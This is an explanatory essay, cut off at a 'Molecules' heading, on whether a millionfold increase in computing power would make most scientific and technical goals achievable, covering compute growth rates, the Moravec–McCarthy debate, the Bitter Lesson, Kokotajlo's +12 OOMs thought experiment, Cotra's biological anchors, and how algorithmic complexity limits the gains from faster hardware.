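# Would a millionfold increase in computing power make most scientific and technical goals achievable?

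## What would a millionfold increase in computing power mean?

Computing power is the rate at which machines perform arithmetic. Scientists use it to forecast the weather, search for new molecules and test designs before anyone builds them, and developers of artificial intelligence use it to train and run their models. One forecast is that if computers became a million or more times as powerful as today's, most goals of science and engineering would come within reach. Even with computers that powerful, many goals might be no closer. Or that much power might be enough, but nobody might be able to build the computers. The forecast is also ambiguous, because "a million times as powerful" can refer to quantities that grow at very different speeds, and "within reach" can mean anything from an answer on a screen to a power plant that feeds the grid.

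### Units and today's scale

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Because the totals are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude and a millionfold increase is six. Training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 million times as much computation (eight orders of magnitude more) as training AlexNet, the image-recognition system that marked a breakthrough in 2012, according to a text that Human Progress reproduced. The two systems are 11 years apart, so the computation used to train AI has already grown more than a millionfold in about a decade.

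Training compute is the total computation used to create an AI model, and inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, and inference takes two. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model; tokens are the words or word fragments it processes.) Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from that model would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so it would have to write about 30 billion such answers to use as much computation as its training did.

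Effective compute also counts the gain from better algorithms. In the podcast episode *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (AXRP, 2024), Sevilla said that the computation a language model needs to reach a given performance had been falling roughly threefold a year. If a developer uses ten times as many FLOP as a year earlier, with methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. The forecast is about computers, so its millionfold increase refers to plain FLOP. A millionfold increase in effective compute would be easier to reach, because better algorithms would supply part of it.

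Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most detailed public records of AI computing. Larger runs may well have happened since, because leading developers rarely disclose such numbers and Epoch has little data on their closed models after early 2025. A run a million times larger than Grok 4's would take about 5 × 10³² FLOP.

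The usual unit for measuring the world's supply of AI chips is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the coarse format that much AI work now uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak rates by that of the H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running, as Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), or 12 million if installation takes two quarters instead of one. The supply has grown a good deal since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

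At their theoretical peak, 16 million H100s would finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over four hours. A run a million times larger would take the same chips about 500 years, and longer in practice, since real workloads never keep chips running at their peak.

Peak rates are also an imperfect measure because they count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need. Part of the past growth in peak rates came from shrinking AI number formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to shrink them further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Useful capacity also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year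 in which raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A machine could therefore be a million times as powerful for one kind of work but fall well short of that for another.

### A million times what?

The millionfold increase could apply to at least three quantities: the largest single training run, the world's whole stock of computing, or the amount of computation that a dollar buys. If any of these grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches a millionfold after 6 / log₁₀(*g*) years, because a million is ten to the sixth power. At fivefold annual growth, that takes 8.6 years. The "or more" in the forecast adds little time, since a ten-millionfold increase would take ten years.

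| Reading | Growth per year | Years to a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| One training run (language models at the frontier, since 2020) | 5x (range 4x–6x) | about 9 (8–10) |
| World stock of AI chips (trend since 2022) | 3.3x | about 12 |
| World stock, at the growth rate of new capacity since 2024 | 2.5x | about 15 |
| Computation per dollar (chips bought since 2023) | 1.49x (range 1.36x–1.66x) | about 35 (27–45) |
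| Computation per dollar (chip generations since the early 2010s) | 1.32x | about 50 |

The growth rates come from Epoch AI, and the years are calculated from them. Training runs have grown fastest because developers have bought more chips, better chips and a larger share of all chips at the same time. The computing power of the sites that house them has grown more slowly, at roughly 2.5x to 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. In a later count by Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to 760,000 in May 2026. According to Our World in Data, a bigger training run typically requires model size, data and computation to grow together.

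A million times the world's stock of computing power is much more than a million times the computing power of one run. It would come to 16 trillion H100-equivalents, or roughly 2,000 for every person alive. Epoch AI measured growth in total capacity of about 3.3x a year since 2022, a rate that would produce a millionfold increase in about 12 years. But the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If those additions keep growing at 2.5x a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too, so 15 years is a better estimate on the current course.

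The stock of computing power grows through both more chips and better chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, split an expected growth of 2.25x a year into 1.65x from larger production and 1.35x from more efficient chips. The overall rate was too low for 2025, when the stock tripled, but the split is useful. If the same proportions held up to a millionfold increase, most of the growth would come from making more chips. There would be about 5,600 times as many of them, each about 180 times as powerful as now.

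Computation per dollar excludes growth that comes from building more factories. A physics department or hospital with a flat budget gets a million times the computation only when the price of each operation has fallen by that factor. Across chip generations, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about 50 years. A newer estimate by Epoch AI, which weights each chip by what buyers spent on it, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 1.7 years, or about 35 years for a millionfold increase. Nvidia's chips have improved more in performance than in performance per dollar. The recent GB300 performs about 200 times as much computation as the P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

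All these durations extrapolate a rate over a far longer period than its data cover, so they should not be read as forecasts. The 35-year figure, for example, rests on twelve quarters, in which performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled annually. The rates in the table also cannot all hold for long, because a single training run can grow faster than the world's stock of computing power only while its developer takes a rising share of the chips. You argues that the recent scaling cannot last without an economic transformation. Still, the gap between 9 years and 50 is too wide for better data to close. A millionfold increase "within a decade" applies to the largest training runs of a few companies, while the computer that an ordinary laboratory can afford would not improve that much until the middle of the century or later.

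### What counts as achieving a goal?

"Achievable" can also mean several things. For example, the goal might be a drug against some disease. In the weakest sense, the goal is achievable if the answer is computable, meaning that a known procedure could calculate, with the operations available, how strongly each candidate molecule binds to a protein involved in the disease. (This is stricter than "computable" in mathematics, where a calculation may take any finite time.) In a stronger sense, a working design is known, so a chemist can name the molecule and the dose and has good reason to expect them to work. In the strongest sense, the drug exists and patients who take it recover. A faster computer could make the binding calculation trivial without helping any patients.

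How much the choice of sense matters depends on the goal, and it helps to sort goals into four kinds.

- **Checkable goals** are those whose solution a computer can verify cheaply. Examples are a formal proof, written so that a program can test every step, and a piece of software that has to pass a set of tests. Here the three senses nearly coincide, since a proof that passes the check is already the finished result. Software is a little weaker, because a program can pass its tests and still fail its users.
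- **Predictions of natural systems** include next week's weather, the climate of 2100 and the shape into which a protein folds. The computer delivers a number or a picture, but only observation can show whether it is right, and for some predictions that observation lies decades away.
- **Designs** are specifications that meet a stated requirement: a chip layout, the composition of an alloy, the shape of a turbine blade. Simulation can judge a design only as far as the simulation is faithful to the material.
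- **Working things** are approved drugs, power plants, vaccines and aircraft. They count as achieved only when they function outside the computer.

Large projects involve several of these. A fusion power project requires predicting how hot plasma behaves, designing the magnets that confine it, and then building the plant. This makes "most scientific and technical goals" hard to count. A list of theorems and programs would contain a great many checkable goals, whereas a list of the purposes for which the public pays for research, such as cures and cheap energy, would consist mostly of working things. With the same increase in computing power, the forecast could therefore be right for the first list and wrong for the second.

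### Two routes from computation to results

Extra computation can serve any of these goals in two ways. The direct way is to do more with existing methods. Researchers can run a weather model on a finer grid, screen a million compounds instead of a thousand, or let an optimisation program try more wing shapes. The gain depends on how quickly the computation needed grows with the size of the problem. That rate is a matter of mathematics and differs enormously between problems.

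On the AI route, the computation goes into training AI systems, or into running more of them for longer, and those systems then do part of the research. They may propose a proof, write simulation code or suggest the next experiment. The gain depends on how much AI improves with more computation, and on whether better AI finds methods that people have missed. Papers suggest that researchers already use AI widely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. An acknowledgement is weak evidence of AI's value, because the researchers might have managed without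 it. Part of the rise in mathematics may also be due to researchers becoming more willing to admit that they used AI. Even so, the higher share in mathematics than in biology is roughly what one would expect if AI helps most where results are easy to check.

The AI and direct routes often overlap. An AI system can write and run a conventional simulation, and a large set of simulations can serve as training data for an AI system. But the routes depend on different measures of computing power. The AI route depends on the size of the largest training run and on the world's stock of chips, which limits how many copies of a finished model can work at once. A laboratory that runs its own simulations on a fixed budget depends on computation per dollar, which has grown the slowest of the three. If recent rates persisted, the AI route would reach a millionfold increase decades before the direct route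 did in most laboratories.

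## Why do some forecasters think computing power is the main thing missing?

Fifty years ago, two researchers at Stanford disagreed over whether artificial intelligence needed a millionfold increase in computing power. Hans Moravec, a graduate student who was trying to make a robot cart see, calculated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times too slow to match a human brain, and he blamed the field's slow progress on that gap. John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford AI laboratory and given the field its name, thought that researchers mostly lacked ideas. Forecasters still have much the same disagreement.

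### A factor of a million in 1976

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated the brain's computing power from its visual system. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and carries about ten images a second. He judged that the visual part of the brain was thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image. That makes 10 billion operations on single image points every second. The PDP-10, the computer he worked on, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image, so the brain was 1.6 million times faster. Counting neurons gave a similar ratio. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain handles 40 trillion bits a second, against at most about 10 million for the PDP-10.

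Both estimates are rough, and the second assumes that a neuron is a simple switch. But Moravec based a precise forecast on them. He expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the power of a million PDP-10s.

Moravec compared the problem to flight. Only a nearly perfect aircraft can take off with a weak engine, but a crude one can fly with a strong engine, and its builders can then improve the wings by trying them out. Moravec thought AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but lacked the computing power to run them, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. Faster computers would let them run the crude methods, compare them and find better ones. He thought AI still needed new ideas, and that more computing power was the quickest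 way to get them.

McCarthy replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he believed that existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. Still, he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

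His best argument used Moravec's own numbers. At 160 seconds per operation, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If Moravec knew a brute-force method for vision, he could have demonstrated it on a single picture. He had not done so, which suggested that he lacked something besides speed.

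McCarthy's test works when a researcher already has a method and only needs to run it, but it works less well when the researcher has to find the method by trial and error. A million attempts at two days each would take more than 5,000 years, so the researcher would never find the method without a faster computer.

McCarthy and Moravec both kept their views. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He regarded heavy computation as a sign of poor understanding. He thought chess programs examined vast numbers of positions because their designers did not know how human players divide a position into parts. This division matters even more in Go, an East Asian board game, and Go programs were still very bad. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec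 (1998) argued that AI had tended to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, but he now expected cheap brain-scale computers only in the 2020s. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he conceded that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning, but he thought this "preposterous" for sensing, because the eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

McCarthy's view was a poor guide to where progress would come from. Within about a decade of his complaint, Go programs beat the best human players using large amounts of computation. No achievement by a large computer can refute him, however, because someone might still find a small program that does the same thing.

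### The bitter lesson and a reply

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), drew a general rule from such cases. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

His explanation is that the price of computation keeps falling, while researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what experts know. Doing so helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but it tends to complicate the program and make it harder to scale up. After some years, a simpler program that uses far more computation overtakes it.

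Sutton gave four examples. In 1997, a program using deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search programs that also learned by playing against themselves had the same success in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

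This record supports the people who bet on computation, but it is not enough to support the forecast. Sutton compared methods with each other, and the best of them can still fail to cure a disease. People also had to invent each winning method, and computing power only determined which invention performed best. In all four fields, success is easy to check, which is not true of many scientific goals. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a commentary on Sutton's essay, the economist DeLong (2025) asks where the set of problems that are sufficiently like search and learning ends. Nobody has established where it ends, and the forecast depends on how many goals fall within it.

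The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that researchers had moved the human contribution somewhere else and then stopped counting it. For example, people had designed the first layers of the image-recognition networks Sutton admired so that the networks could recognize an object wherever it appeared in the picture. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the network's overall design and training method, and they collected and labelled the training images. Where they left something out, the system could fail badly. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

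Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, that chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers used 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20. These are reasons to doubt that computers will become a million times as powerful, but a forecast about what would happen if they did already assumes that increase.

Brooks's point about hidden human work does apply to the forecast. Sutton would partly agree, because he listed convolution, the design feature Brooks had in mind, among the few things that modern vision systems still build in. Systems have needed less tailoring since 2019, as one general design, the transformer, has come to handle text, images and sound. But people still do a great deal of work on the data and the training. If that remains true, laboratories that received a millionfold increase in computing power tomorrow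 would need time and skilled staff to use it.

### The claim as the AI industry makes it

AI companies now make stronger claims than Sutton's. In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a plan to build a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He wrote that if AI keeps improving as OpenAI expects, "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", and that another ten gigawatts might provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. The same month, Fortune (2025) quoted him calling computing infrastructure the basis of the future economy.

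OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in April 2026 that how much a computer can do for its user ultimately depends on the available computing power, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output of large ones if they can afford the compute*. He also suggested that if rival models keep improving at a similar pace, the laboratory with the most computing power will win in the end, as Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reports. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promised that AI could help compress decades of scientific progress into years. Metatrends' *Solving Everything*, a promotional newsletter, went further and took Altman's plan to mean that more computing power would soon solve "ALL of our hardest problems".

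Altman's ten gigawatts would run about 7 million H100s, assuming each chip draws its maximum of 700 watts and servers, networking and cooling double the total. That is less than half of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably already running at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more per watt, but ten gigawatts of them would still fall far short of a millionfold increase. So Altman's claim, which he qualifies with "maybe", is much bolder than the forecast. It implies that the world might need no more computing power than it roughly has now, if the AI running on it were good enough.

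None of these statements explains how the computation would lead to a cure. They also come from people who sell or promote computing power, and Altman calls more of it "the literal key to increasing revenue" in his post. Although the statements are good evidence of what the industry hopes for, they are weak evidence that it will happen.

### Five things to do with a trillion times the computing power

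Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training who later led the AI 2027 scenario, made the fullest attempt to say what the computation would be used for. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) imagines that a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) faster in 2016, with memory and data links to match. In the real world, DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI used about as much to train the language model GPT-3. In the imagined world, they have 10³⁵ FLOP each, but no ideas from after 2020. Kokotajlo sketched five projects for them.

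**OmegaStar** would be a version of AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, making it about the size of a human brain. Kokotajlo estimated that it would need at most 10³⁰ FLOP to play StarCraft as well as AlphaStar does. He would train it on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, in the hope that skills learned in one game carry over to others. He estimated that this would take 10³⁴ FLOP, although 30,000 times 10³⁰ is 3 × 10³⁴. He would use the rest of the computing power to train it to predict text and video and to chat with the public.

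**Amp(GPT-7)** begins with a language model that has 10¹⁷ parameters and learns from 10¹⁷ pieces of text, audio and video. Training it takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. People then write a library of small functions for tasks such as making a plan or checking a fact, and the model learns to combine them. The result is a kind of bureaucracy, in which copies of the model split up a large task, do the parts and assemble the answer. Kokotajlo would create 50,000 bureaucracies, let each make 100 million calls to the model, breed from the best ones and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

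Kokotajlo calculated that the breeding would take 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP. A commenter pointed out that he had used the rate for training a model, which is three times the rate for running one. The calculation also allows only one token per call. With the lower rate and a more realistic 1,000 tokens per call, the total would be about 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, or 500 times the budget, so he would have to use far fewer bureaucracies or generations.

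**Crystal Nights**, named after a short story, would evolve intelligence in a simulated world. Here Kokotajlo relied on an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, of how much computation evolution itself had performed. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP every second. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. (An earlier estimate by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ran from 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹.)

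That is a million times too much even for the Compute Fairy's world. Kokotajlo thought that engineers could make up the difference because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. They could start with large-brained land animals, remove the physical burden of having a big brain, raise the mutation rate and reward creatures for solving puzzles. He noted that dog breeders work much faster than natural selection. He did not show that these shortcuts together would save a factor of a million, and he claimed only one or two orders of magnitude for starting with large-brained animals.

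**Skunkworks** is the only project that mainly takes the direct route. Engineers at NASA had used an evolutionary program to design an antenna. The program varied a design, simulated the result, kept the better versions and started again. A pair of the resulting antennas reached 93% efficiency on a mock-up of the spacecraft, against 38% for a pair that a contractor had designed in the usual way. Kokotajlo imagined doing the same for rocket engines and other machines. Each simulation would use a million times more computation, and the program would try 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations, which would use the other factor of a million.

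**Neuromorph** copies the brain. Simulating a neuron with the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP for each second of activity, so a whole brain takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP per simulated second, or about 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated year. No scanner can record all the connections in a human brain. Kokotajlo would fill the gaps with random but biologically plausible guesses, simulate a year of activity and check whether the brain learned anything. With 10³⁵ FLOP, he could test 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

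He then estimated a 90% chance that at least one such project would produce transformative AI by the end of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His estimate would have been 99% if he had not allowed for other people's disagreement and for possibilities he had not thought of.

### From a thought experiment to a date

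Kokotajlo chose 10³⁵ FLOP because of its place in a forecast that Cotra had published in 2020. Her "biological anchors" model starts with an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she used quantities from biology as reference points. The lowest is the computation a brain performs in one human life, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years at her figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The highest is the computation performed over the course of evolution, at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Estimates for training a neural network about as large as the brain fall in between.

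Cotra spread her probability over this range, with a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP, a figure Kokotajlo measured from her graph. Cotra then projected how quickly computation would get cheaper, spending would rise and algorithms would improve, and used these projections to estimate when a project could afford the required amount. Her median date was slightly after 2050.

Anyone who answers 90% therefore disagrees with Cotra, whose median implies 50%. To show how much this matters, Kokotajlo kept the shape of her distribution below 10³⁵ but raised the total probability there from 50% to 80%, which multiplies every probability in that part by 1.6. Cotra's 30% chance by a little after 2040 becomes 48%, so the median moves about ten years earlier. In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to around 2040. Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier still, and the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025,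 has AI systems overtaking human researchers in 2027.

Both forecasters have moved their dates earlier, but that does not mean either estimated the required computation correctly. Dates can also move because spending rises faster than expected or because new methods turn up. The anchors are only as reliable as the analogy behind them. An aircraft engineer who predicted an airliner's engine power from a bird's muscle power would have little reason to trust the result.

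### What the designs leave out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for Neuromorph that closely resembles McCarthy's reply to Moravec. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped how they connect. At 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second, simulating the worm for a day takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP. Simulating a hundred generations of a hundred worms would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which Shah estimated would cost about $3. He asked why, if Kokotajlo's method can find a working human brain, nobody had used it to produce a working worm.

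Kokotajlo answered that worms may be unusually hard for their size. Genes can specify each of a worm's few neurons separately, whereas the human genome is far too small to do that for billions of neurons. He also said he only wanted a brain that works, not a copy of a real one. In 2005, researchers had used a genetic algorithm to produce a simulated worm with some wormlike behaviour, and he thought this might already count as a success. Shah was not persuaded, because the experiment would cost only $300 even if worms were a hundred times harder. He expected Neuromorph to fail on details that its description leaves open, such as how neurons connect and how signals enter the brain. Trying every combination of these details would soon exhaust the budget.

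I find no simple winner here in the exchange itself, but the burden falls more heavily on Neuromorph.

The worm is the only case in which anyone can check the method today. The best result is partial, and computing power was plainly not the obstacle.

A reviewer commenting beneath the essay complained more broadly that it describes the inputs to the designs but not their outputs. Skunkworks, for example, amounts in the reviewer's view to saying that a trillion times more computation would be useful for engineering simulations. The reviewer also considered a smaller version of Amp(GPT-7), noting that GPT-3's training budget would have been enough for about 1,600 generations of GPT-3 bureaucracies. Nobody had tried this, and the essay doesn't explain why 50,000 generations should succeed if 1,600 would not. Kokotajlo agreed that he had left readers to supply this step, citing lack of space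 and his reluctance to publish a convincing recipe for powerful AI.

Part of Amp(GPT-7) is now ordinary. AI agents break tasks into steps, search the web, and write and run programs, using models far smaller than GPT-7. Developers achieved this mainly through better training, without breeding thousands of bureaucracies. Kokotajlo was right that language models could work this way, but a useful version did not need the enormous computing budget.

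An aerospace engineer raised a different problem with Skunkworks. A lack of good experimental data often limited his work, for instance on how propellant sloshes in a tank in zero gravity. A finer simulation does not help if nobody has measured the behaviour it should reproduce. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He expected better simulations to be more useful than current ones, but did not know whether they would be transformative.

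After these discussions he lowered his answer from 90% to 80% and listed the ways in which a trillionfold increase might not be enough:

- The steady improvement of language models with scale might level off. He gave this about a 20% chance of happening within the first six orders of magnitude. It would probably sink Amp(GPT-7) and perhaps OmegaStar, but he thought that the other three projects would survive.
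- Important tasks might need very long training episodes, because a system that runs a company for a year finds out only at the end whether it did well. He put about 10% on this defeating all the projects.
- Something unforeseen might go wrong, such as a shortage of data. He gave this 5%.

He refused to go much lower just to defer to economists or academic AI researchers. He treats the projects on his list as partly independent, so one can succeed where another fails. That is reasonable for scaling, but less so for Shah's objection, since unspecified details could cause problems for all five. Other informed people were also less confident. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on the computing power of the brain, put the chance at 65% for a trillionfold increase and 25% for a millionfold one.

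### From a trillion to a million

The thought experiment starts from 2020, and the forecast starts from today. A training run a million times larger than Grok 4's would use 5 × 10³² FLOP, which is 200 times less than Kokotajlo's 10³⁵. But algorithms have improved since 2020. At a threefold gain a year, six years of progress are worth a factor of 3⁶, or 729. In 2020 terms the larger run is then equivalent to

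5 × 10³² × 729 ≈ 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP,

which is slightly above Cotra's median. On her distribution of 2020, a millionfold increase from today would thus have a little more than an even chance of being enough for transformative AI. On Kokotajlo's, the chance would be 80% or more.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. To reach 10³⁵, algorithms must have improved by at least 2.4 times a year. At twofold a year, the run would be worth only 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and would fall short of the median. The threefold rate also comes from language models. It says little about simulations of neurons, evolving animals or rocket engines, for which the raw 5 × 10³² FLOP is the safer figure. The five projects therefore shrink by different amounts:

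| Project | Kokotajlo's plan | What 5 × 10³² FLOP buys without better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | 30,000 games | About 500 games |
| Amp(GPT-7) | 10¹⁷ parameters and 10¹⁷ pieces of data, then breeding | About a tenth of the parameters and data, and no breeding |
| Crystal Nights | Evolution with a millionfold saving | Evolution with a 200-millionfold saving |
| Skunkworks | A million times the detail and a million trial designs | One of the two, or a thousandfold of each |
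| Neuromorph | 10 billion simulated brain-years | 50 million simulated brain-years |

The Skunkworks row applies a millionfold increase to whatever an engineering team uses now, and the other rows follow from the budgets above. Better algorithms could restore most of Amp(GPT-7) and perhaps OmegaStar. Crystal Nights would lose the most, because even a million times the world's present stock of AI chips, running at peak speed, would need about 100,000 years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nobody could repeat evolution without enormous shortcuts.

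Kokotajlo said that he could have made much the same point with six orders of magnitude instead of twelve, though not with three. With today's algorithms, a training run of Grok 4's size already achieves what would have taken about a million times GPT-3's training computation using 2020 algorithms. AI systems have become far more capable since 2020, but no change on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed yet. This is only weak evidence against the most optimistic estimates of the computation required, because the economic effects of a new technology can take years to appear, and Kokotajlo had given the outcome until 2030.

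Even if transformative AI were certain to arrive, that would not settle whether most scientific and technical goals would become achievable, because the definition specifies only the size of the change. AI that took over most office work could transform the economy without producing a fusion plant or a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It might well speed up research on both, but how much would depend on how far that research consists of thinking and calculation. The industrial revolution, which the definition uses as its standard, transformed Britain more than a century before doctors had penicillin.

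## Which calculations would a computer a million times faster bring within reach?

On the direct route, the gain from a faster computer depends on how quickly the computation a method needs grows with the size of the problem. With a millionfold increase in computing power, a method whose computation grows in proportion to the problem's size could handle a problem a million times as large, while one whose computation doubles with each added part could handle only about 20 more parts.

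### If computation were unlimited

With unlimited computation, nobody would need clever methods to reach goals whose solutions can be checked. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin stated that every problem with quickly checkable solutions has an algorithm about as fast as the best possible one, apart from a constant factor. He gave no indication of how it worked, according to *levins great discoveries* (2011). He probably had in mind the method now called Levin search.

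Someone who has two programs for a problem and cannot tell which is faster can run both side by side and stop when either finds a correct answer. That takes at most about twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin search does this with all possible programs, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains. Every program is a string of bits, so a computer can list them all. A program's share of the running time halves with each extra bit of its length. Most programs print nonsense or never stop, so the computer checks each output and continues until it finds a solution.

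If the fastest program is L bits long and needs T steps, Levin search takes roughly 2ᴸ × T steps. The factor 2ᴸ stays the same however large the problem gets. *The best algorithm ever* (2023) points out that Levin search can therefore factor whole numbers in a time that grows only as a power of the number's length if any program can, even one that nobody has discovered. This substitutes computing power for missing ideas, as Moravec hoped would be possible.

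The search is impractically slow, though. A program of 1,000 characters is 8,000 bits long, which makes the factor about 10²⁴⁰⁸. A computer a million times faster, or about 2²⁰, would let the search find programs only 20 bits longer, which is two and a half characters. Even a million times the computation used to train Grok 4 would cover only programs of up to 13 characters, at one operation each. The search therefore won't find the ideas McCarthy thought AI lacked if they take even one line to write down.

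Hutter's later version of universal search, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm*, cut the multiplier on running time to 5 and included problems whose answers are hard to check. But it searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, which adds an enormous fixed amount of running time. *The New AI* warns that either the multiplier or the fixed addition may make universal search infeasible in practice. More practical variants reuse subroutines from easier problems. When most of a long program's parts are already in a library, the program can be written in far fewer bits, so 20 extra bits can bring much longer programs within reach.

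### What a factor of a million buys

Michael Garey and David Johnson's *Computers and Intractability* (1979) includes a table, reproduced in *Orders of Magnitude*, of how long algorithms would take on a computer that performs a million operations a second. An algorithm that needs n³ operations for n items would handle 60 items in about a fifth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ would take 366 centuries. A computer a million times faster would cut the 366 centuries to 13 days, but would still need about 380 centuries for 80 items.

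The table below applies a millionfold increase to the largest problem that their computer could solve in an hour.

| Cost for size n | Example | Largest n before | Largest n after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | Testing molecules one by one | 3.6 billion | 3.6 quadrillion | 1,000,000 times |
| n² | Comparing every pair in a list | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 times |
| n³ | Density functional theory | about 1,500 | about 150,000 | 100 times |
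| n⁷ | Accurate coupled-cluster chemistry | 23 | 166 | 7.2 times |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of yes and no | 31 | 51 | 20 more |
| n! | Trying every order of a set of stops | 12 | 17 | 5 more |

If a calculation's running time grows as nᵏ, where n is the size of the problem, a computer a million times faster can solve a problem 10^(6/k) times larger in the same time. If the running time grows exponentially, the same speedup adds only a fixed number of items, however large the problem already is. For a running time that grows as 2ⁿ, OpenDSA's *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures* gives the example of a program that handles 1,000 items in an hour. A machine ten times faster handles 1,003, so a machine a million times faster would handle 1,020.

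Some exponentials are less steep. If each extra item adds only 10% to the computing time, a computer a million times faster can handle about 145 more items in the same time. A method that lowers the growth per item can therefore help more than the faster computer.

### Molecules

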